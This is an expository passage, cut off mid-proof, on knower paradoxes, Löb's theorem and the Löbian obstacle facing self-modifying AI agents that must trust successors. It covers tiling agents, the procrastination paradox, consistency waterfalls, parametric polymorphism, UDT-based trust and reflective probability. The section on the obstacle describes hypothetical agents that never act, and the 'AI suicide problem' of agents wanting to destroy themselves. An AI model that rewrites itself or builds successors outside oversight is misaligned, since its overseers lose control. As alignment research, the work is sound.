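No consistent theory that contains Q has all five. Let D now be a sentence for which Q proves D ↔ ¬B⌜D⌝.

1. The agent believes D → ¬B⌜D⌝, by the arithmetic assumption, and B⌜D⌝ → D, by self-trust. Together these imply ¬B⌜D⌝, so it believes ¬B⌜D⌝.
2. It also believes ¬B⌜D⌝ → D, so it believes D.
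3. By positive introspection, it believes B⌜D⌝.
4. It therefore believes both B⌜D⌝ and ¬B⌜D⌝, contrary to the consistency assumption.

The argument does not require any of the agent's beliefs to be true. If we drop the consistency assumption, lines 1 to 3 still show that the agent believes a contradiction, and by distribution it then believes every sentence.

Bolander proved that the contradiction doesn't require self-trust either if the agent has negative introspection, ¬B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜¬B⌜φ⌝⌝, meaning that whenever it lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it. Suppose this agent believed D. It would then believe ¬B⌜D⌝, by distribution, and B⌜D⌝, by positive introspection. A consistent agent can't believe both, so it doesn't believe D. By negative introspection, it then believes ¬B⌜D⌝. It also believes that ¬B⌜D⌝ implies D, so it believes D, which is a contradiction. Given the other assumptions,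 even an agent that doesn't claim to be right about the world can't have complete and consistent beliefs about its own beliefs.

### Löb's theorem

PA's provability predicate satisfies necessitation, so by the Kaplan–Montague theorem, PA can't prove □φ → φ for every φ if it is consistent. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. His theorem holds for every theory that contains Q and satisfies the three derivability conditions, which are necessitation, distribution and positive introspection with □ in place of K or B.

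Suppose that such a theory proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ for which it proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). It then proves each of the following:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution, used twice.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and □φ → φ.
7. ψ, from line 6 and the equivalence.
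8. □ψ, by necessitation.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The sentence ψ is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's paradox uses a T-sentence to prove any φ, but this argument proves φ only when □φ → φ is provable. If φ is 0 = S0, the result is Gödel's second theorem.

Suppose an agent believes exactly what PA proves, and take a conjecture it hasn't settled. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove "If I can prove this conjecture, it is true" only if it can also prove the conjecture. Everything PA proves is true, so the agent is perfectly reliable, but it can't use its reliability as a premise. The same limit applies to its trust in other agents that reason from the same axioms.

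Löb's theorem applies to any kind of belief that satisfies the three conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that KD45, the standard logic of belief, satisfies all of them, so the theorem applies to any agent that uses KD45 and can form self-referential sentences. KD45 also has the consistency assumption as an axiom. By necessitation the agent believes ¬(0 = S0), so by consistency it doesn't believe 0 = S0. The theory therefore proves B⌜0 = S0⌝ → 0 = S0, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = S0. With full necessitation, then, belief leads to inconsistency even without self-trust or negative introspection. Cieśliński and colleagues obtain the same result for "has probability 1".

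The theorems compare as follows, with P for the predicate in question:

| Theorem | Assumptions about P | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski | P⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for every φ | the theory is inconsistent |
| Kaplan–Montague | P⌜φ⌝ → φ for every φ; necessitation | the theory is inconsistent |
| Thomason | P⌜P⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝ for every φ; P⌜φ⌝ for theorems of Q; distribution; consistency; positive introspection | the theory is inconsistent |
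| Löb | the three derivability conditions; P⌜φ⌝ → φ for one particular φ | the theory proves φ |

Löb's assumptions are the only ones in the table that a consistent theory can meet. His theorem also differs in its conclusion, which concerns one sentence at a time. The Kaplan–Montague theorem uses neither distribution nor positive introspection, so it isn't a special case of Löb's theorem.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

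Löb's theorem can make an agent choose badly without making its beliefs inconsistent. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent and its universe are two programs that contain each other's source code, and the universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

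Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true too, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
3. So □P → P. This reasoning uses nothing except the two programs, so the agent's theory can carry it out.
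4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true, and its proof is correct. The mistake is using an ordinary conditional to judge an action that the agent won't take. More time to think doesn't help, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

### Belief as an operator

One way to avoid the contradiction is to make K an operator instead of a predicate. A predicate applies to a term that names a sentence, while an operator, like ¬, attaches directly to a sentence. K(d(x)) is then ungrammatical, because d(x) is a term, so the proof of the diagonal lemma can't produce a sentence D equivalent to ¬KD. All the assumptions about knowledge and belief above are then consistent, because giving Kφ the same truth value as φ makes even Kφ ↔ φ true for every φ.

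More realistic interpretations usually follow Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, in which an agent knows φ if φ holds in every possible world the agent can't rule out. The drawback is that an agent that knows φ must also know every sentence logically equivalent to φ, however hard the equivalence is to prove. Some truths are also impossible for a particular agent to believe. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) discusses such sentences.

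The best known is Moore's sentence, "p, and the agent does not believe p". This can easily be true, but an agent that believed it would believe p, and so by positive introspection believe that it believes p, while also believing that it doesn't. This doesn't make the theory inconsistent, but it means that an agent with consistent beliefs can't believe the sentence.

Operators prevent the paradox only if nothing else supplies the self-reference. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* recreates the knower paradox with an operator by adding the troublesome sentence as an axiom. Bolander also cites work from the 1980s and 1990s showing that the inconsistencies return when a language with operators can code its own sentences and substitute into them.

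The main drawback of using operators is that the agent can express less. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" is ∀x(K_Sue(x) → K_Bill(x)), which requires K to be a predicate because it applies K to a variable. In one of Bolander's examples, the software agents Bill and Sue search the internet for information about cool jazz. A third agent, Ole, works out that Bill has visited every site that Sue has. Ole should conclude that Bill knows at least as much as Sue about the subject, question only Bill, and give Sue a new task. One could add an operator for "knows at least as much as", but each further notion of this kind would need its own operator and axioms. An agent with only the basic operators also can't say that everything it believes is true, or that some of its beliefs are false.

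### Restricting the sentences

Another repair keeps K as a predicate but applies the assumptions only to certain sentences. The agent can still form the sentence D but has no axioms from which to derive a contradiction about it. In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that the assumptions in Bolander's versions of the Kaplan–Montague and Thomason theorems are consistent if they cover only "regular" sentences. In a regular sentence, K applies only to the codes of particular regular sentences and never to a variable, so regular sentences express no more than an operator could. This restriction excludes D, but it also excludes Ole's conclusion about Bill and Sue.

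In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result to sentences that use special variables to generalize over propositions. Bolander objects that their theorem, as stated, is almost trivial, because a special predicate limits what these variables range over and the axioms allow that predicate to apply to nothing.

Bolander's own extension allows K to apply to a variable x only inside a subformula ∀x(α(x) → β(x)), where α(x) represents a set of regular sentences and so limits x in advance. He calls sentences that meet this condition "protected". The robot can now express its ignorance by saying that it knows no basic sentence about the striped block, where a basic sentence is an atomic sentence without K, or the negation of one. This statement is no longer about itself, and the limit to basic sentences also avoids a conflict with logic, since the robot does know that the striped block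 is either on the floor or not.

In the proof, sentences are points in a graph, and arrows run from each sentence to those its truth value depends on. Once Bolander removes the arrows that make no difference, no endless path remains among the protected sentences, so each gets its truth value from simpler ones, much as in Kripke's least fixed point. All the assumptions above, and even the T-sentences, are therefore consistent for protected sentences.

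The theorem doesn't show by itself that one can add the robot's ignorance as a further axiom, because in the model that Bolander constructs, the robot knows every true protected sentence, including where the striped block is. The restriction also weakens some general claims. For example, "I have no contradictory beliefs" has to become "I have no contradictory regular beliefs". There is little room to relax the restriction, because the theorem fails if α(x) may represent any set of sentences in which K applies to variables only inside coded sentences.

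### Weaker self-knowledge

A third repair allows all sentences but limits the agent's self-knowledge, so that its knowledge can be factive without its knowing this. The obvious objection is that truth is part of what "knowledge" means, so anyone who has the concept knows that knowledge is factive. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) answers with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge in mathematics. Mathematicians might learn that mathematics is sound from an argument outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one.

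One can also use a truth predicate to express factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) does this in a consistent theory with predicates for both knowledge and truth. Deriving D from K⌜D⌝ then requires a further step from T⌜D⌝ to D, which a theory of type-free truth need not allow for every sentence.

Cieśliński and colleagues start from a theory in which the agent assigns probability 1 to everything the theory proves (necessitation). Neither positive nor negative introspection can be added as an axiom, but the converse of positive introspection can: if the agent is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. Their argument against positive introspection applies necessitation to a consequence of that axiom, so it doesn't rule out an agent that has positive introspection but isn't certain of everything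 that follows from having it.

Provability in PA is a simple example of knowledge with limited insight. Let K mean "PA proves", and add K⌜φ⌝ → φ to PA for every φ. The resulting theory's axioms are all true, so it is consistent. The agent's knowledge is factive, satisfies distribution and has positive introspection. By Löb's theorem, though, the agent knows K⌜φ⌝ → φ only when it knows φ. It also lacks the negative introspection that Bolander's robot needed. Since PA is consistent, it proves no sentence of the form ¬K⌜φ⌝, so the agent never knows that there is something it doesn't know.

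## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does?

An agent that believes exactly what PA proves can't use its own reliability as a premise. It needs that premise once it can build another agent or rewrite its own program, because it then has to rely on conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design tiles if agents with that design build successors that share it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* concerns how the original agent can trust that all these successors will keep goals similar to its own.

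### An agent that acts only on proof

Let T again be a theory such as PA or ZFC, and let G be a sentence stating that the agent's goal is achieved. For each possible action b, the agent searches for a proof in T of "if the agent does b, then G", written b → G. It does b only if it finds such a proof. If it finds no proof for any action, it takes a default action that its designers consider acceptable, such as doing nothing.

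One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. The parent must then prove that building this successor leads to G. Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* that a realistic model must not let the parent do this by working out everything the successor will do. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the parent has to reason about those actions in general terms. The paper calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

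The parent can read the successor's program, which suggests a general argument:

1. If the successor does b, it has found a proof of b → G in T′.
2. So b → G is true.
3. The successor does b, so G.

Line 1 follows from the program and line 3 is logic. Line 2 goes from "the successor proved it" to "it is so", and for this the parent needs

□′(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b, where □′ means "T′ proves". These are instances of the reflection principle for T′, which writers on tiling call its soundness schema. (The parent also needs a separate proof that the default action is acceptable.)

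Suppose T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T proves one of these instances only if it already proves b → G. If the parent could prove b → G for every b, it would know that any action achieves the goal, and its successor would have no reason to search for proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also affects an agent that doesn't want to change anything. In this model, leaving its program alone amounts to building an identical successor, which the agent can't justify either. The blog post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls one consequence the AI suicide problem. Most such agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they can't prove they will be safe in the future.

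### Descending through weaker theories

The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can run the three-line argument for a successor that uses T+2. That successor can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. The last agent has no soundness schema, so the chain stops there.

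Starting at T+1,000,000 only postpones the end of the chain. T+ω, which combines all the theories T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, proves the soundness schema for each of them but not for itself. An agent that uses T+ω therefore has to pick some finite n and build a successor that uses T+n, which leaves n steps in the chain. The chain still ends if it starts at T+(ω+1), which proves the soundness schema for T+ω, or at a higher ordinal, because each agent's ordinal must be smaller than its parent's and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

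### Is Tarski's theorem to blame?

The Löbian obstacle comes from unprovability, not undefinability. By Tarski's theorem, T can't express in a single sentence that all its theorems are true. The soundness schema avoids this limit by using a separate axiom for each sentence, so it needs no truth predicate. An agent with a fixed goal needs even less, since it cares only about sentences of the form b → G, and a partial truth definition covers those. For example, if they are all Π₁, the agent needs "every Π₁ theorem of T is true". T can express this statement and prove it equivalent to Con(T), but can't prove the statement itself.

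The sentence 0 = S0 shows the difference more clearly. We can know that it is false without defining truth, but a consistent T can't prove the soundness schema even for it.

A truth predicate does help an agent trust weaker theories. CT proves that every theorem of PA is true, so for any arithmetical goal, an agent that uses CT can trust a successor that uses PA. The agent can also prove by induction that PA+n is sound for every n, because if all theorems of PA+n are true, so are the axioms that PA+(n+1) adds.

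But the agent can't justify a successor that uses CT, because the claim "whatever CT proves is true" implies Con(CT) even when restricted to arithmetical theorems. Further truth predicates only add levels above CT, so each successor must still use a theory lower in Tarski's hierarchy than its predecessor's, and the chain of agents ends in the same way.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose we give agents the missing trust as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need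 to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

Yudkowsky had named this the procrastination paradox. If all the agents use a single theory, the trust axiom makes it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. An apparently safer option is an endless sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, …, each with the soundness schema for the next. Agent n uses Wₙ and has plenty of time to search for a proof in it that some later agent will press the button. Unless it finds one, it presses the button itself.

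1. By its program, agent 1 either presses the button or has found a proof in W₁ that some later agent will.
2. W₀ has the soundness schema for W₁, so in the second case W₀ implies that some later agent does press the button.
3. In both cases some agent after agent 0 presses it. W₀ proves this, so agent 0 finds the proof and does nothing.
4. The same goes for agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, so nobody presses the button.

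Each Wₙ thus proves a false sentence. If each theory in an endless chain proves, for every sentence φ, that φ holds if the next theory proves it, then the theories can be consistent but not sound. They have only nonstandard models, as in Visser's theorem about reversed truth predicates.

The Löbian obstacle is useful in the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it takes the default action, which here is to press the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as how the paradox is solved in ZFC, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

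### An endless chain of theories

Herreshoff proposed making the chain endless, with each theory referring to later ones, an arrangement that became known as a waterfall. The simplest version defines Wₙ as PA plus the soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies this definition, even though each theory is defined in terms of the next.

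Unfortunately, these theories are inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "some Wₖ is consistent".

1. For every k, Wₖ proves that Wₖ₊₁ is consistent, and so it proves E. PA can verify this from the definition.
2. Now reason in PA + E. Some Wₖ is consistent, and it contains PA and proves E. So PA + E is consistent.
3. PA + E has just proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves ¬E.
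4. Every Wₖ contains PA, so it proves both E and ¬E.

Line 1 requires PA to prove that *every* theory in the chain trusts the next. The repair makes each theory's trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". Wₙ now has the soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁ only on the condition ψ(n). If ZFC is consistent, each Wₙ can prove ψ(n) by calculation, so it still trusts its successor. But PA can't prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving Con(ZFC), so line 1 fails.

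The repaired theories are consistent, but they trust each other about everything and so fall to the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a solution worked out with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. It weakens the trust to consistency:

Wₙ := PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Wₙ₊₁)).

The proof that W₀ is consistent starts inside ZFC.

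1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some least n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. PA can check this, so the extra axiom of Wₙ has a false condition and adds nothing. Wₙ is just PA.
2. Wₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and Wₙ₋₂ to PA with the axiom that *this* theory is consistent. The theories down to W₀ form a finite tower, and ZFC proves that all of it is consistent.
3. So ZFC proves: if ZFC is inconsistent, then W₀ is consistent.
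4. Now step outside ZFC. If W₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction. By line 3 it would then prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent itself.

So if ZFC is consistent, W₀ is too. Each later theory is then also consistent, because if Wₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Wₙ would prove both that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it isn't. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and every theory in the chain is sound.

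An agent that knows its successor's theory Wₙ₊₁ is consistent can trust the Π₁ sentences that theory proves, since a consistent Wₙ₊₁ can't prove one that has a counterexample. Agents in this chain can therefore pursue goals such as "the world is never destroyed", provided that a finite calculation settles whether the world has survived up to any given time. They can't defer to each other about Σ₁ sentences such as "someone eventually presses the button".

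Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare plans. In their model, an untrusted component suggests an action, and a verifier accepts it only with a proof that it is expected to do at least as well as the default. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards get less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. "Plan A is worth at least as much as plan B" means that for all times s and t, A's total weighted reward up to s, plus the most A could still earn after s, is at least B's total weighted reward up to t. If the rewards and weights are computable rational numbers, this is a Π₁ sentence, and each agent can trust its successor's proofs of such comparisons.

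The drawback is that each successor must use a slightly weaker theory than its parent, since Wₙ proves Con(Wₙ₊₁) and Wₙ₊₁ doesn't. Fallenstein points out that the loss is small, because from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, the usual measure of a theory's strength. Stronger forms of trust can't work this way indefinitely. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that no algorithm can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. (Roughly, a theory is 2-consistent if every Σ₂ sentence it proves is true.) They ask which less computable sequences are possible, and find that the answer depends partly on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

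Adding truth predicates doesn't make the stronger chain work. The blog post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* starts from predicates whose T-sentences cover only formulas with higher-numbered predicates, and makes the T-sentences for level n conditional on ψ(n). A reader's variant of the theory is consistent if ZFC is, but it proves each ψ(n) and therefore all the T-sentences of Visser's theory, which has no standard model. The post reaches the same conclusion through Yablo's paradox, since the theory refutes every sentence on Yablo's list.

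### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other proposal, which first appeared in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds to T a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number, and the schema

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

for every formula φ. Here □ refers to provability in the enlarged theory itself, Tκ. If κ is positive, whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

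If T is sound, then by induction the theorems of Tκ are true for every natural number κ. When κ is 0, the schema holds trivially, so all the theorems are true. When κ is 1, the schema requires the theorems to be true when κ is 0, and they are, so the axioms and therefore the theorems are true when κ is 1 as well. The same argument works for each later number. When φ is 0 = S0, the schema gives "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Tκ doesn't prove κ > 0.

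Now let each agent's goal be that the world stays safe during the current step and the κ steps after it. Assume that the default action is safe. A parent can justify an exact copy of itself:

1. It checks that its own action keeps the world safe during the current step.
2. If κ = 0, its goal requires nothing more.
3. If κ > 0, the copy will act only on a proof in Tκ that its action keeps the world safe during the next step and the κ steps after that. By the schema, the action really does keep the world safe during the next step and the κ − 1 steps after that.
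4. Together these are the current step and the κ steps after it, which is what the parent needed.

The copy can justify its own successor in the same way, and the chain never has to end. Since the theorems are true for every value of κ, the world stays safe for any number of steps. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0 and that Tκ is inconsistent, but in that case its goal covers nothing beyond the current step.

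This also prevents procrastination. An agent that wants someone to press the button within κ steps can't leave it to a successor, because it can't prove that there will be a next step before the deadline. However, the approach only works for goals that can be divided into steps and counted with κ, which excludes the goal that someone press the button at some time or other.

| Proposal | Successor's theory | Trust covers | Main cost |
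|---|---|---|---|
| T+3, T+2, … | weaker | all sentences | the chain ends |
| Waterfall with full soundness | the next in an endless chain | all sentences | unsound; agents procrastinate |
| Waterfall with consistency | the next in an endless chain | Π₁ sentences | agents must keep changing theories |
| Parametric polymorphism | the same | sentences with κ lowered by one | goals must divide into steps |

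### Copies and notebooks

The consistency waterfall and parametric polymorphism each avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* examines their remaining flaws. In one test, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proof, so it would like to save time by taking the same action. An agent with parametric polymorphism can't do this, because it trusts its copies about later steps but not about the current one.

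A reader objected that an agent shouldn't be able to trust such a successor. If a perfect predictor announced that the agent was about to take some action, the agent could infer that the action was safe and take it for that reason, whatever the action was. The post now specifies that the copy must have done the work itself instead of imitating someone else.

An agent may also need to trust its own past reasoning. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem φ, runs out of memory and writes φ in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and concludes that it once proved φ, written □φ. By Löb's theorem, it can't in general infer φ from □φ without finding the proof again. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on □φ or □□φ exactly as it would act on φ, without adding a rule for inferring φ from either. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, since the agent can't tell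 from watching its copy how many boxes to put in front of φ.

### Expected utility in place of proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof. Their agents maximize expected utility, and an agent trusts a successor (or its later self) if the agent doesn't prefer to modify it. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and presents its results as preliminary mathematical sketches.

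The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In the version called UDT 1.1, it chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. The theorem is easy to prove for this version if the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same expected utility as another policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent settles all its future actions in a single calculation, contrary to the Vingean principle, so it doesn't need to trust a successor.

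UDT 1.0 chooses only the action for its current observation and remains uncertain about its other choices, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button on two occasions and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. An agent like this might well want to modify itself, so a theorem has to assume that such problems don't arise.

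The main theorem considers an action m that rewires the agent so that it will respond to a later observation with a certain action a. The argument runs:

1. By a fairness assumption, m is worth as much as pretending to do m and then responding with a anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of a current action without self-modification and a later response.
3. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least that much if it knows only that its later response will be the one from the best combination, without knowing which response that is.
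4. By a coordination assumption, this is also the response that its own decision rule will pick. It knows that it follows this rule, so the condition in line 3 adds nothing to what it already believes.
5. So m is worth no more than the best action without self-modification.

This agent improves on UDT 1.1 because it doesn't have to know what it will do later. However, line 3 now serves the same purpose as the soundness schema did for agents that rely on proof. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid the agent from assuming line 3, but the agent has no argument for it. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

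The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response and don't lead to further modifications. Its nested expectations require a probability distribution that can describe itself, which brings back problems of self-reference. The paper suggests combining the theorem with existing work on such distributions, but that framework isn't computationally feasible.

The conclusion is also weaker than in the original model, where an agent that proves b → G knows that its goal will come about. This agent knows only that it has nothing to gain by rewiring itself.

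### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

Nobody expects real AI systems to act only on formal proofs, as Fallenstein and Soares conceded in the abstract reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). They defended proof as the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in general terms. The institute employed them and organized much of the work on tiling.

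Their 2014 paper gives two further reasons to take the obstacle seriously. First, a self-improving system will probably use some kind of formal logic when it needs very high confidence about the source code of its next version. Second, the story of the button requires only enough trust in the successor, not proofs, so similar problems may arise in systems that reason in other ways. They cite a theory that used probabilities in place of proofs, in which the procrastination paradox arose in almost the same form.

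They also apply the results to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better than staying as it is. A Gödel machine can't verify a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than none, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent verifier would accept every proposal, which could include the best possible one.

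Sceptics have replied in online discussions that real agents can't pass a task on forever. If there is a last step, the last agent presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to expect this. Defenders answer that even in the infinite case, a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, so the agent's reasoning must be missing something. The sceptics' point is sound for any chain with a known end, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because an agent already faces it when building only one successor with its own theory.

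One can also keep part of the system fixed and let only the rest change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues for self-modifying programs in which every change comes with a proof. A language model, a person or a search procedure proposes the change and the proof, and a small trusted program, the gate, checks the proof before admitting the change. According to Amin, this has become practical because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can write both the modifications and the proofs.

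Her example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. Normally (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) has no meaning because 2 is not a function. One proposal makes a number in first position multiply the numbers after it. It comes with a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that the new rule only extends the old ones. The gate accepts this proposal, so (2 3 4) now gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

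This interpreter never has to show that every change the gate approves in future will be good. The gate judges one change at a time, and the people who rely on it assume, from outside the system, that Lean can be trusted. The gate's own criteria can also change, but only through another gate one level up, much as in Tarski's hierarchy. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate are impossible in principle. Löb's theorem gives one example. If a gate admitted a new gate only with a proof, in the first gate's own theory, that everything the new gate accepts is true, it would have to reject an exact copy of itself.

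## Can degrees of belief do what a truth predicate cannot?

Agents that act only on proof either accept a sentence or don't, but most beliefs come in degrees, and a degree between 0 and 1 looks like a natural value to assign to the liar sentence. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a language can contain a symbol for an agent's own probabilities, including the probabilities of sentences that contain the symbol, and that the agent can know these probabilities to within any margin of error. The work came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they were looking for a way around the Löbian obstacle. MIRI announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

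### Probabilities for sentences

Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA. An assignment P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent over T if

- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

It follows that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ) and that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability.

A coherent assignment P amounts to a probability distribution over complete theories extending T. To draw a theory from this distribution, we start with T and go through all the sentences in some order. We add each sentence φ with its conditional probability under P, given the choices so far, and otherwise add ¬φ. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, and it contains φ with probability P(φ). Every such theory has a model, so P(φ) is also the probability that φ holds in a randomly chosen model of T.

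We add a symbol Pr to the language, so that Pr(⌜φ⌝) stands for the probability of φ, and extend T's induction axioms to formulas with Pr. P is a function that we describe from outside, while Pr is a symbol in the agent's own language. Coherence alone doesn't make them agree, because a coherent P can give probability 1 to both φ and the sentence Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0.

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

The obvious way to connect P and Pr is to require, for all rational numbers a and b and all sentences φ, that if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) = 1. No coherent P meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence for which T proves G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1.

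1. Suppose P(G) = 1. Taking a and b both to be 1, we get that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1 has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to ¬G, so P(G) = 0.
2. Suppose P(G) < 1, and choose a rational b between P(G) and 1. Then Pr(⌜G⌝) ≤ b has probability 1. This implies G, so P(G) = 1.

Christiano and his co-authors use strict inequalities instead. Their reflection principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

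Here a can be below 0 and b above 1. Line 2 still works, so P(G) = 1. But line 1 fails, because we now get from P(G) = 1 only that Pr(⌜G⌝) is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99 and so on, and each of these sentences is compatible with Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* applies the principle to liar sentences with other thresholds. Let H be equivalent to Pr(⌜H⌝) < 0.7.

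1. If P(H) were less than 0.7, then Pr(⌜H⌝) < 0.7 would have probability 1, and so would H.
2. If P(H) were greater than 0.7, then Pr(⌜H⌝) > 0.7 would have probability 1, and H would have probability 0.
3. So P(H) = 0.7.

The agent is certain that its probability for H lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within any narrower interval around 0.7. It is 70% confident that this probability is below 0.7.

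### Why such an assignment exists

For H alone, a graph of the probabilities H can have against x shows why there is a solution. Suppose the agent is certain that Pr(⌜H⌝) is arbitrarily close to some number x. If x is less than 0.7, H must have probability 1, and if x is greater than 0.7, H must have probability 0. If x is exactly 0.7, the agent may still be unsure whether Pr(⌜H⌝) is above or below 0.7, so H can have any probability from 0 to 1. The graph is therefore vertical at 0.7 and meets the diagonal, where the probability of H equals x. With exact self-knowledge, x = 0.7 would allow only probability 0, so the graph would jump across the diagonal without meeting it.

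The general proof treats all sentences at once. It uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for spaces of infinite dimension.

1. **The space.** Let A be the set of all coherent assignments. It is convex, because any weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, which means here that every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a member of A. To find one, choose a subsequence whose values for the first sentence converge, then a subsequence of that for the second sentence, and so on. The limit is coherent because both conditions for coherence survive limits.
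2. **The map.** For each P in A, let R(P) contain every sentence a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b for which a < P(φ) < b really holds. Let f(P) be the set of all assignments in A that give probability 1 to everything in R(P). We want a P that belongs to f(P), because that P satisfies the reflection principle.
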